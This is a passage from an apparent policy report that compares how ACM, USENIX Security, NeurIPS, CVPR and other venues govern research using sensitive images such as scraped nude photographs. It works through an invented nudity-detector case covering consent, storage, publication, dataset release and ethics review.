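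ACM asks less of reviewers, who have "the opportunity" to consider whether the authors treated people ethically but are responsible for this only if the program chair or editor says so. Chairs must tell authors about the policy and decide how to check compliance, but questions about human participants on the review form are optional. A chair could meet these duties with a link in the call for papers and a minimal check.

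### What FAccT and CCS add

ACM conferences may set stricter rules than the policy but not weaker ones. Some also get help from the special interest groups that sponsor them. *Ethics and Conduct*, from SIGCHI, ACM's group on human-computer interaction, describes a committee that can advise authors and volunteers on ethical issues during review.

The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) publishes research on the social effects of computing. Its author guide (FAccT, 2026) makes the ACM code the basis for judging ethical questions and lists breaches of ACM policies, including the code, as grounds for desk rejection. The guide also lists concerns that reviewers should flag to the program chairs, including privacy, the improper treatment of human subjects, and the use of "unethically collected datasets" or retracted ones. This wording covers authors who reuse somebody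 else's dataset, whereas the consent clause in the NeurIPS code covers only those who create one.

FAccT says papers that rely on sensitive user data "must adhere to precepts of ethical research", including secure storage and "voluntary and informed consent when appropriate". It does not say when consent is appropriate. The ethics statement was optional in 2026, so authors did not have to discuss storage, consent or where their photographs came from. The only compulsory statement concerned generative AI, and authors risked desk rejection if they didn't disclose using it, even to correct grammar.

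FAccT has since moved towards requiring an ethics statement. In the guide for its 2027 conference, FAccT (2026) changed "can be included at submission time" to "should", but it still lists the statement among the sections that authors "may" include. It also added respect for human rights to the precepts.

The ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) asks for more in writing. Its 2026 *Call for Papers* requires an appendix called "Ethical Considerations" in papers with potential ethical concerns, such as research on human subjects or user data. Papers that omit a required appendix risk desk rejection. The appendix should weigh risks against benefits and describe what the authors did to reduce harm. Authors decide for themselves whether their paper raises concerns, although CCS tells those in doubt to include the appendix. The requirement therefore depends partly on authors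 recognizing a concern, and a team that regards scraped photographs as ordinary training data may not see one.

CCS calls IRB approval "neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient". Since a conference cannot relax ACM's policy, authors should read the first part as applying only where local rules do not require approval. For detailed guidance, CCS follows the ethics policy of USENIX Security, a conference run by a different society.

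### Who can investigate an ACM paper, and what can follow

Before publication, the program chairs handle any allegation about a conference paper. They must either work with the authors to bring the paper into compliance or reject it. Compliance may be impossible for photographs collected without consent, since the authors rarely know who the people are and cannot ask them afterwards. Removing the photographs from the paper would stop further exposure, but they would still have been collected without consent.

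*Submitting and Investigating Claims* lets anyone file a claim about a paper ACM has published, without ACM membership or any connection to the paper. A woman who recognises herself in a figure could file one, and so could any other reader. Claimants must give their names, which ACM tries to keep confidential, and supply detailed evidence with page references. ACM then notifies the accused authors, hears their reply, and may consult subject experts, the program chair and the original reviewers. ACM's Publications Board decides whether the paper broke the policy on human participants, with advice from ACM staff and the board's Ethics and Plagiarism Committee. Either side can appeal within 30 days if it has new material or substantive information that might change the decision (ACM, 2025).

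ACM's *Penalties for Publication Violations* (2023) has five levels:

| Level | When it applies | What follows for a published paper and its authors |
|---|---|---|
| I | A correctable mistake, or no intentional misconduct | Published correction and an official warning |
| II | Harm that calls for retraction, even if it came from carelessness | Retraction |
| III | Conduct that a reasonable person would have known was inappropriate | Retraction and a one-year ban from ACM venues |
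| IV | Intentional or repeated misconduct | Retraction and a two-year ban |
| V | Egregious misconduct, or repeated significant misconduct | Retraction, a five-year ban, notice to employers and referral to ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics |

The bans cover reviewing and organising as well as publishing. Breaching the human-participants policy can bring a penalty of Level II or higher. That should mean at least retraction, but the policy also mentions a milder option, a "Note of Concern" on the paper's web page. None of the five levels mentions removing a paper, which ACM's policies list separately from retraction, so someone who wants her photograph taken down should ask for removal explicitly.

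ACM can also act under the code itself, but only against members. Under the procedure in force in 2022, ACM normally required a complaint within 180 days of the violation, though the ethics committee's chair could accept later ones. People often discover they are in a dataset years after its release, so this limit could exclude many of them. Sanctions ranged from a letter of admonishment to a publishing ban or expulsion.

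ACM seems to receive few complaints about research on people. Its *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* lists 82 new claims in fiscal year 2025, including 62 about authorship, a category that covers plagiarism, and 14 about peer review. Another three were about falsification and research misconduct, two about coercion or harassment, and one about a conflict of interest. There is no category for human participants, although the three misconduct claims could include such a case. None of ACM's ten published examples of violations involves research on people either.

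This is weak evidence that ACM's papers comply. Writers may well come across copies of their own sentences, and software can find them too, but a person in a scraped photograph will probably never hear of the paper. The process is also slow. ACM received 376 complaints from 2017 to 2025, and those it investigated and resolved took 7.7 months on average. It upheld 115, so it does use its powers, but apparently not yet for this purpose.

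### USENIX Security's rules in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, USENIX Security required authors to consider ethics thoroughly and to act ethically, but called its guidelines "one possible starting point" and said authors did not have to follow them precisely. It encouraged authors to think about everyone the research might affect and to apply the principles of the Menlo Report.

USENIX Security added a default method of ethical analysis to its rules for 2026. Every paper must have an appendix of up to one page called "Ethical Considerations", placed between the main text and the references. The appendix must contain a stakeholder-based analysis, which describes everyone the research could affect and how, unless authors justify another approach. Authors must include the appendix even if they think their work raises no ethical concerns.

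Authors must also be ready to attest, when they register a paper, that they have read the ethics guidance, that they believe their research and their plans for it are ethical, and that the appendix complies with the guidelines. Chairs may desk reject a paper if its ethics statement is missing or inadequate, or if the appendix has the wrong title. Reviewers assess the ethics of every submission.

Some of the 2026 changes matter especially for work with images. In 2025, research teams had to consider their members' wellbeing, for example when the work exposed them to disturbing content. Teams now also have to explain what they did about it and what risks remained, and to show that their most junior members could make decisions that were right for them. This would apply, for example, to a doctoral student whose supervisor asks her to label thousands of abusive pictures.

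The rules on breaking terms of service, which scrapers often do, have become looser in one respect. Under the 2025 guidelines, authors were supposed to discuss their justification in the paper. In the 2026 version, they are expected to have weighed the risks and concluded that the breach was appropriate, but the guidelines allow for some wanting to leave out the details.

USENIX Security does not accept IRB approval as a substitute for ethical analysis, because boards are not expected to know security research well. CVPR, by contrast, tells authors that stating their approval is sufficient. USENIX Security also does not let authors justify a procedure only by saying that earlier work used it, since circumstances differ and an action that was once acceptable may no longer be. This matters for nudity detection, where many teams reuse a dataset because others have used it.

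### A stakeholder analysis, step by step

Suppose a team wants to measure how quickly leaked intimate photographs spread, so it downloads photographs from several forums and uses software to match the copies.

The team begins by listing the stakeholders. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (Davis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a stakeholder as anyone who can affect the research or be affected by it. It separates direct stakeholders, who take part in the research or interact with it, from indirect ones, who are affected by its consequences. Its sample list includes people whose data appears in a dataset, the operators of the systems under study, the research team, vulnerable groups, other researchers, and adversaries who might misuse the results. For the forum study, the list would include the people in the photographs, the users who posted them, the forums'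 operators, the team members who might see the pictures, and services that try to remove such material.

It is not obvious whether the people in the photographs are direct or indirect stakeholders. Davis and colleagues count data subjects as direct stakeholders, although these people have no contact with the team and probably do not know it exists. USENIX Security asks authors to consider all stakeholders, so the label matters little as long as data subjects are included. An author who starts from the people she has dealt with could easily leave them out.

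Next, the team works out how the research could affect each group, and it has to assess the research process separately from publication. Downloading the photographs creates new copies, which team members may see and a thief could steal from the team's server. In the published paper, naming a forum could send it visitors, and explaining how the software matches copies could help uploaders evade detection. The same explanation might also help a service that removes such images.

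USENIX Security distinguishes tangible harms, such as financial loss or exposure to disturbing content, from violations of rights that cause no tangible harm. One of its examples is studying data that people "expect and desire to be private". This standard depends on what people expect and want, even when strangers can already reach the data. A leaked photograph is therefore still a privacy problem, even if the research team stores it securely and nobody looks at it.

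The authors then describe what they did about these effects, and must include harms they could not prevent. The forum team might have converted each picture to a short numerical fingerprint, deleted the picture at once, and left the forums unnamed. It still did not ask anyone in the photographs for consent, and the appendix would be incomplete if it left that out.

Finally, authors have to justify their decisions to do the research and to publish it. They may weigh harms against benefits or ask whether the work violates anyone's rights, and these approaches can lead to different conclusions. The forum study might help thousands of people get their photographs removed, which favours it on balance. But it uses photographs of people who never agreed, which counts against it under respect for persons. If the approaches conflict, authors should say which they followed and why, and they are encouraged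 to state any assumptions about how likely each outcome was. In this case, the main assumption is that removal services will use the results.

USENIX Security accepts that sometimes the most ethical choice is not to do the research, or not to publish it. It also tells authors not to choose a decision first and then look for an argument to support it. This is good advice, but it comes too late for anyone who reads it while preparing a submission. Authors who decided against the research have no paper to submit, and those who submit must attest that they believe they acted ethically, so nearly every ethics appendix will conclude that the work was ethical. Reviewers learn more from the stakeholders and unmitigated harms listed in an appendix than from its conclusion.

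When authors discover a harm only after the work is done, USENIX Security generally wants them to take responsibility for it, document it, and say what they have done to put it right, though it may still reject the paper. It explicitly treats it as unethical to foresee a possible harm, go ahead anyway, and then write about how others might avoid it. For example, a team that knew it had no consent cannot make its work ethical by recommending that future researchers ask for it.

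### Sharing research materials when they are sensitive

USENIX Security also requires an "Open Science" appendix that lists every artifact reviewers need to evaluate the paper, such as datasets, scripts and source code, and says where to find it. The conference introduced its open-science policy in 2025, and for 2026 it expects the materials to be available at submission. The aim is sound, since other researchers cannot check a result without seeing the data. But sharing a dataset of intimate images could mean distributing them without consent, which is itself image-based sexual abuse.

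Under the call for papers, authors who cannot share an artifact must explain why, and preventing harm to the people studied is among the reasons it gives. USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy*, a short page for the people who evaluate artifacts, states that not sharing materials publicly and permanently leads to immediate rejection, even after conditional acceptance. Authors still don't have to release their photographs, though that page alone might suggest they do. Like the call, the instructions for accepted papers (USENIX Security, 2026) allow authors to withhold materials if they explain why.

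If authors provide an artifact at submission, acceptance depends on its "continued public availability". Authors who upload sensitive images only for reviewers may therefore be committing to keep them public, so it is safer not to upload them.

A good answer in the appendix would list the image dataset as an artifact, state that the authors will not release it, and give a reason specific to the people shown. "Privacy concerns" alone is too vague for a reviewer to assess. The authors should also offer what they can share safely, such as code, labelling instructions and aggregate results. A list of web addresses is a poor substitute for the images because anyone can use it to download them again.

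CCS has a similar rule and encourages authors who cannot share everything to provide "partial, synthetic, or redacted artifacts". Synthetic pictures could work if they do not depict real people. A partial release would still violate the people whose intimate photographs it included without their consent. Redaction can be incomplete, and the audit of CommonPool by Hong and colleagues found that automatic blurring had missed a great many faces.

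Withholding the images makes results obtained on them harder to check, such as a claim that a nudity detector is 95% accurate. CCS warns that reviewers may be unable to evaluate a contribution that depends on a missing artifact if the authors do not convincingly justify its absence. Authors could also test the detector on a smaller set of images from people who agreed to their release, which would give reviewers a test they could run.

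Reviewers should read the two appendices together. An author who refuses to share her photographs because exposure would hurt the people in them has conceded that the photographs are sensitive. Her ethics appendix then needs to explain why collecting them was acceptable, and its analysis is incomplete if it does not mention those people.

### General principles and a written argument

ACM's policy is stronger on consent than USENIX Security's. It requires authors to follow the principle of informed consent, and ACM can impose penalties over a paper years after publication, whatever the authors wrote in it. USENIX Security has no rule against research on images collected without consent. It expects authors to identify the problem and argue their case, so a skilful writer could get such a paper accepted if the reviewers found the benefits persuasive.

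USENIX Security makes it easier for reviewers to notice a problem. Its reviewers get a page that should name the people affected, and they can object if it doesn't. At FAccT in 2026, a sentence in the methods section might have been a reviewer's only sign that a dataset contained scraped photographs. Accepted USENIX Security papers must include both appendices in print, so later readers can compare the argument with the work. The obvious risk is that authors learn to write a fluent page without much thought, and the experience of security conferences gives some evidence on whether they do.

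In its instructions for accepted papers, USENIX states that when it receives a notice of copyright infringement, it must unpublish the work until the matter is resolved. The instructions contain no similar provision for someone who objects to appearing in a figure, so a photographer could have a clearer way to get a picture taken down than the person in it.

CCS authors are subject to ACM's policy and penalties, and must also write an appendix guided by the USENIX rules if their papers raise ethical concerns. These are probably the most demanding requirements described here for a team with scraped intimate photographs, provided the team recognises that its paper raises a concern.

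## Checking a paper that uses sensitive images against the rules

Suppose a university team wants to build a better nudity detector. It scrapes open forums and image-hosting sites for 10,000 nude photographs of people who look like adults, hires annotators online to label the images, and keeps the files on a laboratory server. It prints six of the photographs in its paper and puts the whole dataset online. Nobody in the pictures knows about the project, and the university's review board has declared it exempt because the pictures were public. A year later, a second team downloads the dataset to test its own detector.

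The case is invented, but Cintaqia and colleagues found published papers that did each of these things. The table gives each venue's most relevant rule for each step. If a venue has only general wording about risk or harm, a reviewer can still object but has to make the argument herself.

| Step | NeurIPS | ICML | CVPR | ACM | USENIX Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping | Consent, or an explanation | Board approval or exemption is enough | An account of consent, unless a board approved | Informed consent if the pictures are private; the code expects consent anyway | A justification |
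| Labelling | Minimum wage for annotators | General wording on risk | General wording on harm | General wording on harm and privacy | An account of how the team protected people who saw disturbing content |
| Storage | Stronger security for more sensitive data | General wording on risk | General wording on harm | Collect little and decide how long to keep it | A justification |
| Printing | No rule on figures | People should not be identifiable | No rule on figures | Unjustified disclosure counts as harm | A justification for publishing |
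| Release | Safeguards for risky data | General wording on risk | A dataset counts as a contribution only if authors release it | Unjustified disclosure counts as harm | Authors may withhold data if they explain why |
| Reuse | Consent clause does not apply | General wording on risk | Checks encouraged, not required | The code expects consent for a new purpose | Earlier use is no justification |

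### Collecting the photographs

In *Proposing an Interactive Audit Pipeline for Visual Privacy Research*, DeHart, Xu and colleagues (2021) asked why research on personal images is excluded from the procedures that other studies of people have to follow. At NeurIPS, the rule on human participants applies only to research with "direct interactions", so it does not cover the scraping. The consent clause does apply because the team created a dataset, and the team should therefore explain why it was unable to ask for consent.

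The team would probably write that it could not contact 10,000 people whose pictures strangers had posted under false names. This is true, but it does not explain why the team needed those pictures when it could have paid consenting adults. A reviewer should ask for that explanation too, even though the clause does not clearly require it.

Some research has no such substitute. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examines sexualised images of real people that users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, produce. Pictures of volunteers could not show what those users did. The researchers had approval from their ethics board and first asked X for access to data under the EU's Digital Services Act. X refused, so they collected public posts in a way they admit probably broke its rules. They argue that the public interest in the results outweighs the limited harm. That argument fits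 CVPR's question of why going ahead was ethically appropriate better than it fits the NeurIPS clause, because they don't claim that they were unable to ask for consent. It is still a much better reason than the detector team has.

The most serious objection under the NeurIPS code probably rests on its ban on circulating work that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". Cintaqia and colleagues note that image-based sexual abuse is illegal in many countries. If somebody posted the photographs without consent, a detector trained on them arguably builds on a crime. The team could reply that it doesn't know which pictures, if any, were leaked. That reply is weak if the team chose forums where people often post leaked pictures, but the code does not specify how much an author has to know.

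The other venues would treat the same facts differently. ICML would accept the board's exemption, while CVPR's rules, read strictly, would still call for an explanation of consent. USENIX Security would expect the team to justify its treatment of the people in the photographs. The team would have the most trouble at an ACM conference, where either the policy on human participants or the code of ethics calls for consent, whether someone leaked the pictures or the people in them posted them publicly.

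A reviewer at any of these venues can ask which sites the pictures came from, whether the team tried to contact anyone, and what it told the review board. A board that read only "publicly available images" in the application may not have known that the people in them were naked.

### Labelling and storing them

The rules protect annotators more clearly than the people in the images. In addition to the NeurIPS rule on pay, FAccT (2026), an ACM conference, tells reviewers that improper treatment of data annotators is a reason to look at a paper more closely. A reviewer should ask whether the annotators knew what they would see before they started, and whether they could stop without losing pay.

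Annotation also affects the people in the photographs, since each annotator is another stranger who sees them. Cintaqia and colleagues count annotation as a form of distribution, and criticize papers for being unclear about who did it and how the researchers kept the images from spreading further. The closest NeurIPS provision covers secure storage and distribution, but it is advice rather than a rule. A reviewer can still ask whether the annotators used their own computers and whether they could save the files.

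IRB approval for labelling can also mislead reviewers. A board might approve the work with annotators as a study of human participants without assessing the photographs, and the authors could then truthfully report IRB approval. CVPR accepts a statement that a board approved the use of personal data, so a reviewer might assume that the approval covers the photographs too. She should ask exactly what the board approved.

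The team might say only that it stores the files on a secure server. McDonald, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *(Mis)use of Nude Images in Research*, a talk by the same group as Cintaqia and colleagues, recommend that papers also say who has access and when the researchers will delete the images. The Grok study gives more of this detail than most. Its researchers removed user names before saving anything, kept the data on their own institution's servers, and analysed it with open-source models also run there. The last measure is easy to overlook, but sending nude photographs to a commercial AI service for labelling gives the company copies of them.

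The detector team could also blur faces as it downloads the pictures, because whether a picture shows nudity rarely depends on the face. It would have to blur faces in the non-nude pictures too, or the detector might learn that a blurred face means nudity. Blurring does not make the pictures anonymous, though. Andrews and colleagues cite work in which software recognised people with blurred faces from the rest of their bodies more often than chance. Someone who knows the person may also recognise them by a tattoo.

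Of course, none of these precautions means much if the team then puts the same files online.

### Printing six examples

None of NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR has a clause on nude photographs in figures. ICML comes closest, because it wants people to be unidentifiable in research outputs, and a figure is plainly a research output. The NeurIPS privacy clause concerns what datasets expose, so a reviewer would have to argue that printing a picture from a dataset exposes the person in it. That argument isn't difficult to make, but an author could dispute it.

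NeurIPS was more direct in its *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers*, where it asked whether the use of data could be "degrading or embarrassing for some people". The current NeurIPS code has no such wording, though CVPR still asks authors the same question. ECCV is stricter because its publisher has a rule on written consent.

Printing is still the easiest step to judge, because readers know what a nude photograph looks like and the pictures add almost nothing to the paper. McDonald and colleagues suggest using drawings or written descriptions to show where the detector fails. *BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) tests tools meant to stop AI software from undressing people in photographs, so it has to show what that software produces. It uses only computer-generated people in its figures and still covers their intimate areas.

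The reviewer should ask the detector team to remove all six pictures from the paper, the supplementary material and any preprint. Blurring the faces is not a good compromise when the figures serve so little purpose. At ICML, which publishes the original manuscript of every accepted paper, she should also ask the chairs to withhold that version. The reviewers and chairs have already seen the photographs by then, so a clear instruction to authors before submission would do more good than a request afterwards.

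### Releasing the dataset

The release is the worst step in the case because it is itself image-based sexual abuse. It is also the step the team can expect some credit for.

If the detector team submits to the NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets, it has to share the photographs before anyone has judged whether it should. In its reviewing guidelines for that track, NeurIPS (2026) says datasets should be available to all reviewers and chairs at submission, without a personal request to the lead researcher. It allows gated access, where users must first obtain credentials, in rare cases where ethical or public-interest reasons require it. The team could argue that its dataset is such a case, but it would then be admitting how sensitive the photographs are.

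Authors in this track also describe their data in a standard machine-readable file. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, warned that submissions without the required responsible AI information would be flagged during review. Among other things, reviewers look for an account of personal or sensitive information, and the file helps them find it. But the automatic check tests whether the information is present, not whether the dataset is acceptable, so a dataset described as "nude photographs of identifiable people, collected without consent" could pass.

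Reviewers are also supposed to use their own judgement. NeurIPS gives two examples of papers to send for ethics review that closely resemble this case. In one, the reviewer is unsure whether a dataset was collected with respect for privacy and consent. In the other, a dataset on child safety lacks suitable gated access, and the reviewer doesn't know the field well enough to help the authors fix it.

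Restricting access to the dataset would reduce the harm but not remove the objection. The 2023 NeurIPS guidelines said that distribution of sensitive or biometric data "should be more controlled", which favours a request form over an open download. McDonald and colleagues say that researchers should not redistribute nude datasets at all, because that distributes intimate content without consent. Their argument is stronger for this dataset, since the people in it did not agree to any release, even one limited to approved researchers.

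A reviewer should therefore ask the authors to cancel the release and should judge the paper on the detector alone. This would put them at a disadvantage, particularly at CVPR, where they could no longer claim the dataset as a contribution. The reviewer should at least not mark the paper down because others can't download the data.

### When a second team uses the data

The second team reused the first team's dataset and did no scraping of its own, so most venues require much less of it. The NeurIPS consent clause does not apply, and CVPR only encourages the team to find out whether anyone consented. The team must follow the dataset's licence, which is easy to do even though the first team had no permission from the people shown and probably none from the photographers. Only FAccT and USENIX Security clearly hold people responsible for the data they reuse.

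A team that reuses an existing dataset can inherit abuse images with it. In the NudeNet collection of more than 700,000 images, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found nearly 680 that it knew or suspected to be abusive or harmful material of minors. Over 120 of them showed identified or known victims. The collection had been available for download since June 2019. The Centre did not search for abuse images that were new to it, so there may have been more. After it sent a removal notice, the website that distributed the collection stopped offering those images. This may not count as withdrawal under the NeurIPS code, which covers datasets that their creators have taken down.

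The charity also looked at 50 academic projects connected with NudeNet. Thirteen used the dataset, and 29 relied on a classifier or model built from it. The rules on withdrawn data cover datasets but not software trained on them, so they don't apply to those 29 projects. McDonald and colleagues advise researchers who need a nudity detector to use an existing one instead of collecting more pictures. This avoids scraping pictures of more people, but the detector may have been trained on data that nobody should have collected. Even Qiwei and colleagues, who avoided real people in their own dataset, measured nudity partly with a NudeNet detector.

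Using such a detector seems far less serious than using the pictures, because the detector shows nobody's body to anyone. A reviewer could reasonably accept it if the authors say what they know about the training data. If the second team wants the photographs themselves, she should also ask how the creators obtained them, whether a competent organisation checked them for child abuse material, and whether the paper's main result would hold without them.

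### Faces, hospital scans and children

If the 10,000 pictures were ordinary portraits from public profiles, the consent clauses would still apply, but releasing the pictures would not be sexual abuse. ACM's policy on human participants might not apply, because people who post a portrait openly can hardly expect it to stay private. The legal objections would become more important. Andrews and colleagues point out that an Illinois law on biometric data requires consent even for public images, and the EU's ban on untargeted scraping for facial recognition databases may apply. A reviewer would first want to know what the faces are for. Researchers who check whether face detectors miss darker-skinned people, and then delete the pictures, could have a good enough explanation for proceeding without consent, but researchers building a system to identify strangers probably could not.

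Hospital scans held under a review board's approval raise fewer problems at the collection step. A statement of the approval satisfies CVPR, and evidence of it satisfies ICML. If the board waived consent, the authors can explain to NeurIPS that an independent body assessed the risks before the study began. ACM's confidentiality principle also applies. Release is harder to justify, because approval to study scans inside a hospital does not by itself permit putting them online. The reviewer should ask whether the board's decision covers sharing. Gated access suits these scans much better than it suits the nude photographs, because a board can set the terms and patients can agree to them.

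No explanation justifies using nude or sexual pictures of children. Possessing them is a crime in most countries, so the NeurIPS ban on work that builds on illegal activity applies without the earlier doubts about what the authors knew. A reviewer who suspects that a dataset contains such pictures should not download it to check. She should tell the chairs, who can contact an organisation with authority to examine the files.

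This possibility also affects the original case, because people who "look like adults" may be 16. The team might say it filtered out minors with software. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested more than 20 automatic methods of finding children in captioned images, and the best found 94% of them. If 100 of the 10,000 photographs showed minors, a filter that good would miss about six. It could well do worse on older teenagers in pictures without captions. A reviewer should ask how the team established people's ages, and should not be reassured if the team judged by appearance.

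Many studies can lawfully use ordinary photographs of children, such as pictures of a school playground. The 2023 NeurIPS guidelines asked whether authors who work with minors had put "relevant safeguards" in place, but didn't name any. Andrews and colleagues want both a guardian's consent and the child's own agreement, and they would exclude a child who refuses even if the guardian consents. A team that scrapes playground pictures can't get the guardian's consent or the child's agreement.

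### Whether detectors need real photographs

The detector team can reasonably argue that platforms rely on nudity detectors to find intimate pictures posted without consent, so a bad detector hurts the same people the ethics rules are meant to protect. A detector also has to work on the pictures people upload, with poor light, odd angles and every kind of body. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* reports that existing classifiers tend to make mistakes on people with lighter skin and on younger people. Researchers could hardly have found these errors without varied pictures, and developers need such pictures to correct them.

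Two recent studies show that researchers can sometimes do protective work without the sensitive material. Creţu and colleagues wanted to know whether removing children from training data stops an image generator from producing child abuse material. They could not ethically or lawfully generate such material, so they tested whether the generator could produce a child wearing glasses. The substitute works because both tasks require the model to combine "child" with something else. Even after filtering, a user needed at most 12 prompts to get a picture of a child wearing glasses with high probability.

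Qiwei and colleagues had a similar problem, because testing protection against AI undressing requires trying to undress the people in the pictures. They judged that this could harm a real person even if she had agreed to it, so they generated pictures of 648 clothed adults instead. They treat the history of nonconsensual nude images in machine learning as a constraint on how they work, but not as a reason to avoid the problem.

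These studies disprove the claim that research on sexual images always needs real ones. But both test how image generators behave, so they do not show that a nudity detector can be built without real images. A detector has to recognise real bodies in photographs, so a team that trained one only on generated people would need to show that it also works on real ones.

But the team could collect real photographs with consent, by paying adults to contribute pictures taken in poor light and at odd angles, with the agreement of everybody in the frame. This would be slower and more expensive, and 10,000 pictures might be out of reach for a small laboratory. McDonald and colleagues conceded in 2024 that there was "not a better solution right now" than scraping, and asked researchers to do it more carefully. In a NeurIPS paper a year later, Cintaqia and colleagues called on the field to stop. In the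 shorter version of the paper, they still allow that some tasks may need highly sensitive data, and propose collecting it with consent through a body that the contributors help to govern.

The need for realistic data is a reasonable argument for training on real pictures and a weaker one for scraping them. It does not justify printing the six examples. It also does not justify offering the photographs as an open download, because a platform can use the finished detector without them.

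### General principles or specific rules

Someone who thinks the present rules are adequate could point out that they had few gaps in the worked case. NeurIPS and ACM both have principles on consent, privacy and harm, and no sensible reader would think they allow a team to publish strangers' nude photographs. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for conferences on language technology, shows how a reviewer can apply such principles. One model review in its *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* concerns authors who used a false account to enter a website, scraped its users' posts, and released them with the usernames and without consent. The reviewer finds a breach of the general code of ethics without needing a specific rule about forum posts.

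Specific rules can also miss harms they don't name. Tech Policy Press' *Consent, Not Nudity, Should Define Image-Based Abuse Laws* describes a man who stalked a British woman, posted her ordinary selfies on pornographic sites and invited explicit comments. None of the pictures was intimate, so a law about intimate images would not cover the abuse. A conference rule about nudity could have the same gap, and authors might take it to mean that anything short of nudity is acceptable.

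The opposing view is that reviewers need a clear rule. A reviewer is usually an expert in computer vision with several papers to read. When authors give a reason for not obtaining consent, as the code allows, a reviewer who thinks the reason is poor has no text to cite. NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) list eight areas of risk, and intimate images would fall under a broad heading on privacy, copyright and consent. Another reviewer could accept the same reason without misreading anything. Authors therefore cannot predict the outcome, which is unfair to those who would have followed a clear rule.

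Cintaqia and colleagues lean towards this second view. In their NeurIPS paper they conclude that norms on the use of nude images are "sparse", and they end with a call to action for publishing venues. They know that general rules exist. In their earlier talk, McDonald and colleagues addressed their recommendations partly to conferences, "many of which have codes of conduct and existing ethical guidelines". They recommended that researchers print no examples, not redistribute the dataset, and say how they store and delete it, which is much more concrete than those codes. They also observed, in the shorter version of the paper, that researchers handled nude images in almost the same way as other data, as one would expect if the rules don't distinguish between them.

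The worked case partly supports each side. A reviewer already has enough grounds to object to the release, which is itself a form of abuse and is illegal in many places. The case against printing the pictures is nearly as strong. General principles help much less with the scraping, where NeurIPS lets authors explain themselves, and with reuse, where its consent clause does not apply. A short rule against printing or sharing intimate images without the consent of the person shown would still be useful, because reviewers would not have to argue the point and authors would know what to do before they submit. It could define "intimate" by what the person would expect to keep private, which would also cover some pictures without nudity. Venues would still need their general principles for portraits, scans and the selfies on the pornographic site.

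Published papers alone cannot settle the disagreement, because a nude photograph in one may mean either that the venue had no suitable rule or that it had one and nobody applied it. Telling these apart requires knowing what reviewers do when they notice an ethical concern.

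## How machine-learning conferences flag ethical concerns, and what they catch

A reviewer who objects to the nudity detector paper can say so in her review, where the objection counts like any other weakness. At NeurIPS and ICML she can also flag the paper for a separate review by someone who knows more about research ethics. NeurIPS reviewers flagged 958 papers in 2024, about one submission in eighteen. The chairs very rarely reject a paper as a result, and nobody knows how many problems reviewers overlook.

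### A flagged paper at NeurIPS in 2026

Reviewers had from 29 May to 25 June to read their papers. They could use a question on the review form about ethical concerns to flag a paper for a possible breach of the Code of Ethics. Area chairs could also flag papers, and NeurIPS told them to make sure that any questionable paper was flagged.

NeurIPS set a narrower test for its evaluations and datasets track. Reviewers should flag a paper only if it appears to raise an issue under the code and they don't feel able to judge how serious the issue is or to suggest a remedy. If they can, they should address it in their review. NeurIPS gives the example of a benchmark built from news articles that weren't filtered for racist or misogynistic content, where the reviewer knows enough to propose a fix.

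This saves the ethics reviewers' time, but the clearest cases may go unflagged. Under these instructions, a reviewer who is certain that the detector team should cancel its release of 10,000 nude photographs has no reason to flag the paper. It might never reach an ethics reviewer, and it would not appear in the conference's count of flagged papers.

Ethics reviewers are volunteers who describe the risks and harms they see in a paper and recommend changes. In 2026 NeurIPS asked each of them to review up to five papers, either between 6 and 20 July or in an emergency period from 22 July to 13 August. Authors saw their reviews on 22 July and could discuss them until 3 August, but they could not upload a new version of the paper, so the detector team could only promise to remove its six printed photographs. An emergency ethics review could arrive after 3 August, too late for the authors to respond.

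Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS have no vote on whether a paper is accepted. NeurIPS calls the main reviews the "sole decision-making process" for accepting papers. Only the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, and they do so only for gross violations of the code. In its 2023 guidelines, NeurIPS left such rejections to the area chairs.

Suppose the ordinary reviewers like the detector, but the ethics reviewer advises the team to remove the photographs from the paper and cancel the release. The team agrees, and the chairs accept the paper. That would be an improvement, but the published results would still depend on 10,000 scraped photographs. Ethics review at this stage works best on what authors can still change, such as figures, release plans and explanations.

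NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers. It publishes the ordinary reviews of every accepted paper, but the authors decide whether to make the ethics review public. So a reader who finds a nude photograph in a NeurIPS paper with no public ethics review can't tell whether reviewers missed the problem or the authors kept the ethics review private.

### How ICML, CVPR and ICLR differ

ICML's procedure is similar to that of NeurIPS. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, a study of reviewing at ICML 2026, reproduces the review form, which has a box for flagging the paper, a list of the expertise an ethics reviewer would need, and a space for explaining the concern. All three are optional, so a reviewer can flag a paper without saying why.

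CVPR tells reviewers to inform the area chairs and program chairs if a paper uses personal data without describing how its authors followed ethical principles, or if they see "GLARING violations". Reviewers should not deal with such issues themselves. CVPR's 2026 guidelines do not mention a pool of ethics reviewers. Its training material lists what reviewers should report, including unethical data use, privacy violations and the use of withdrawn datasets. After reporting a problem, reviewers carry on reviewing the paper as if no violation had taken place.

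Separating the two questions has some merit because it keeps reviewers without ethics training from marking papers down on a hunch. But everything then depends on six program chairs, who had about 900 area chairs and senior area chairs to help them in 2026. CVPR keeps its reviews private, so outsiders cannot count the reports or see what came of them.

CVPR's reviewers also have less to report when a paper reuses data, because the reviewer guidelines tell them not to penalise a paper that uses an existing public dataset for not discussing ethics approval. This protects the second team in the worked case. The reviewer guidelines are stricter on new datasets, and they keep the advice on ethics approval that CVPR dropped from its 2026 author guidelines.

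At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large machine-learning conference, five chairs sorted through 190 flagged papers in 2023 (ICLR, 2023). They dealt with plagiarism cases and studies of people that carried no obvious risk, and sent riskier studies to an ethics committee. If authors had no legitimate right to use their data, the paper went to senior organisers and the conference's lawyers. The committee reviewed at least 20 papers in detail.

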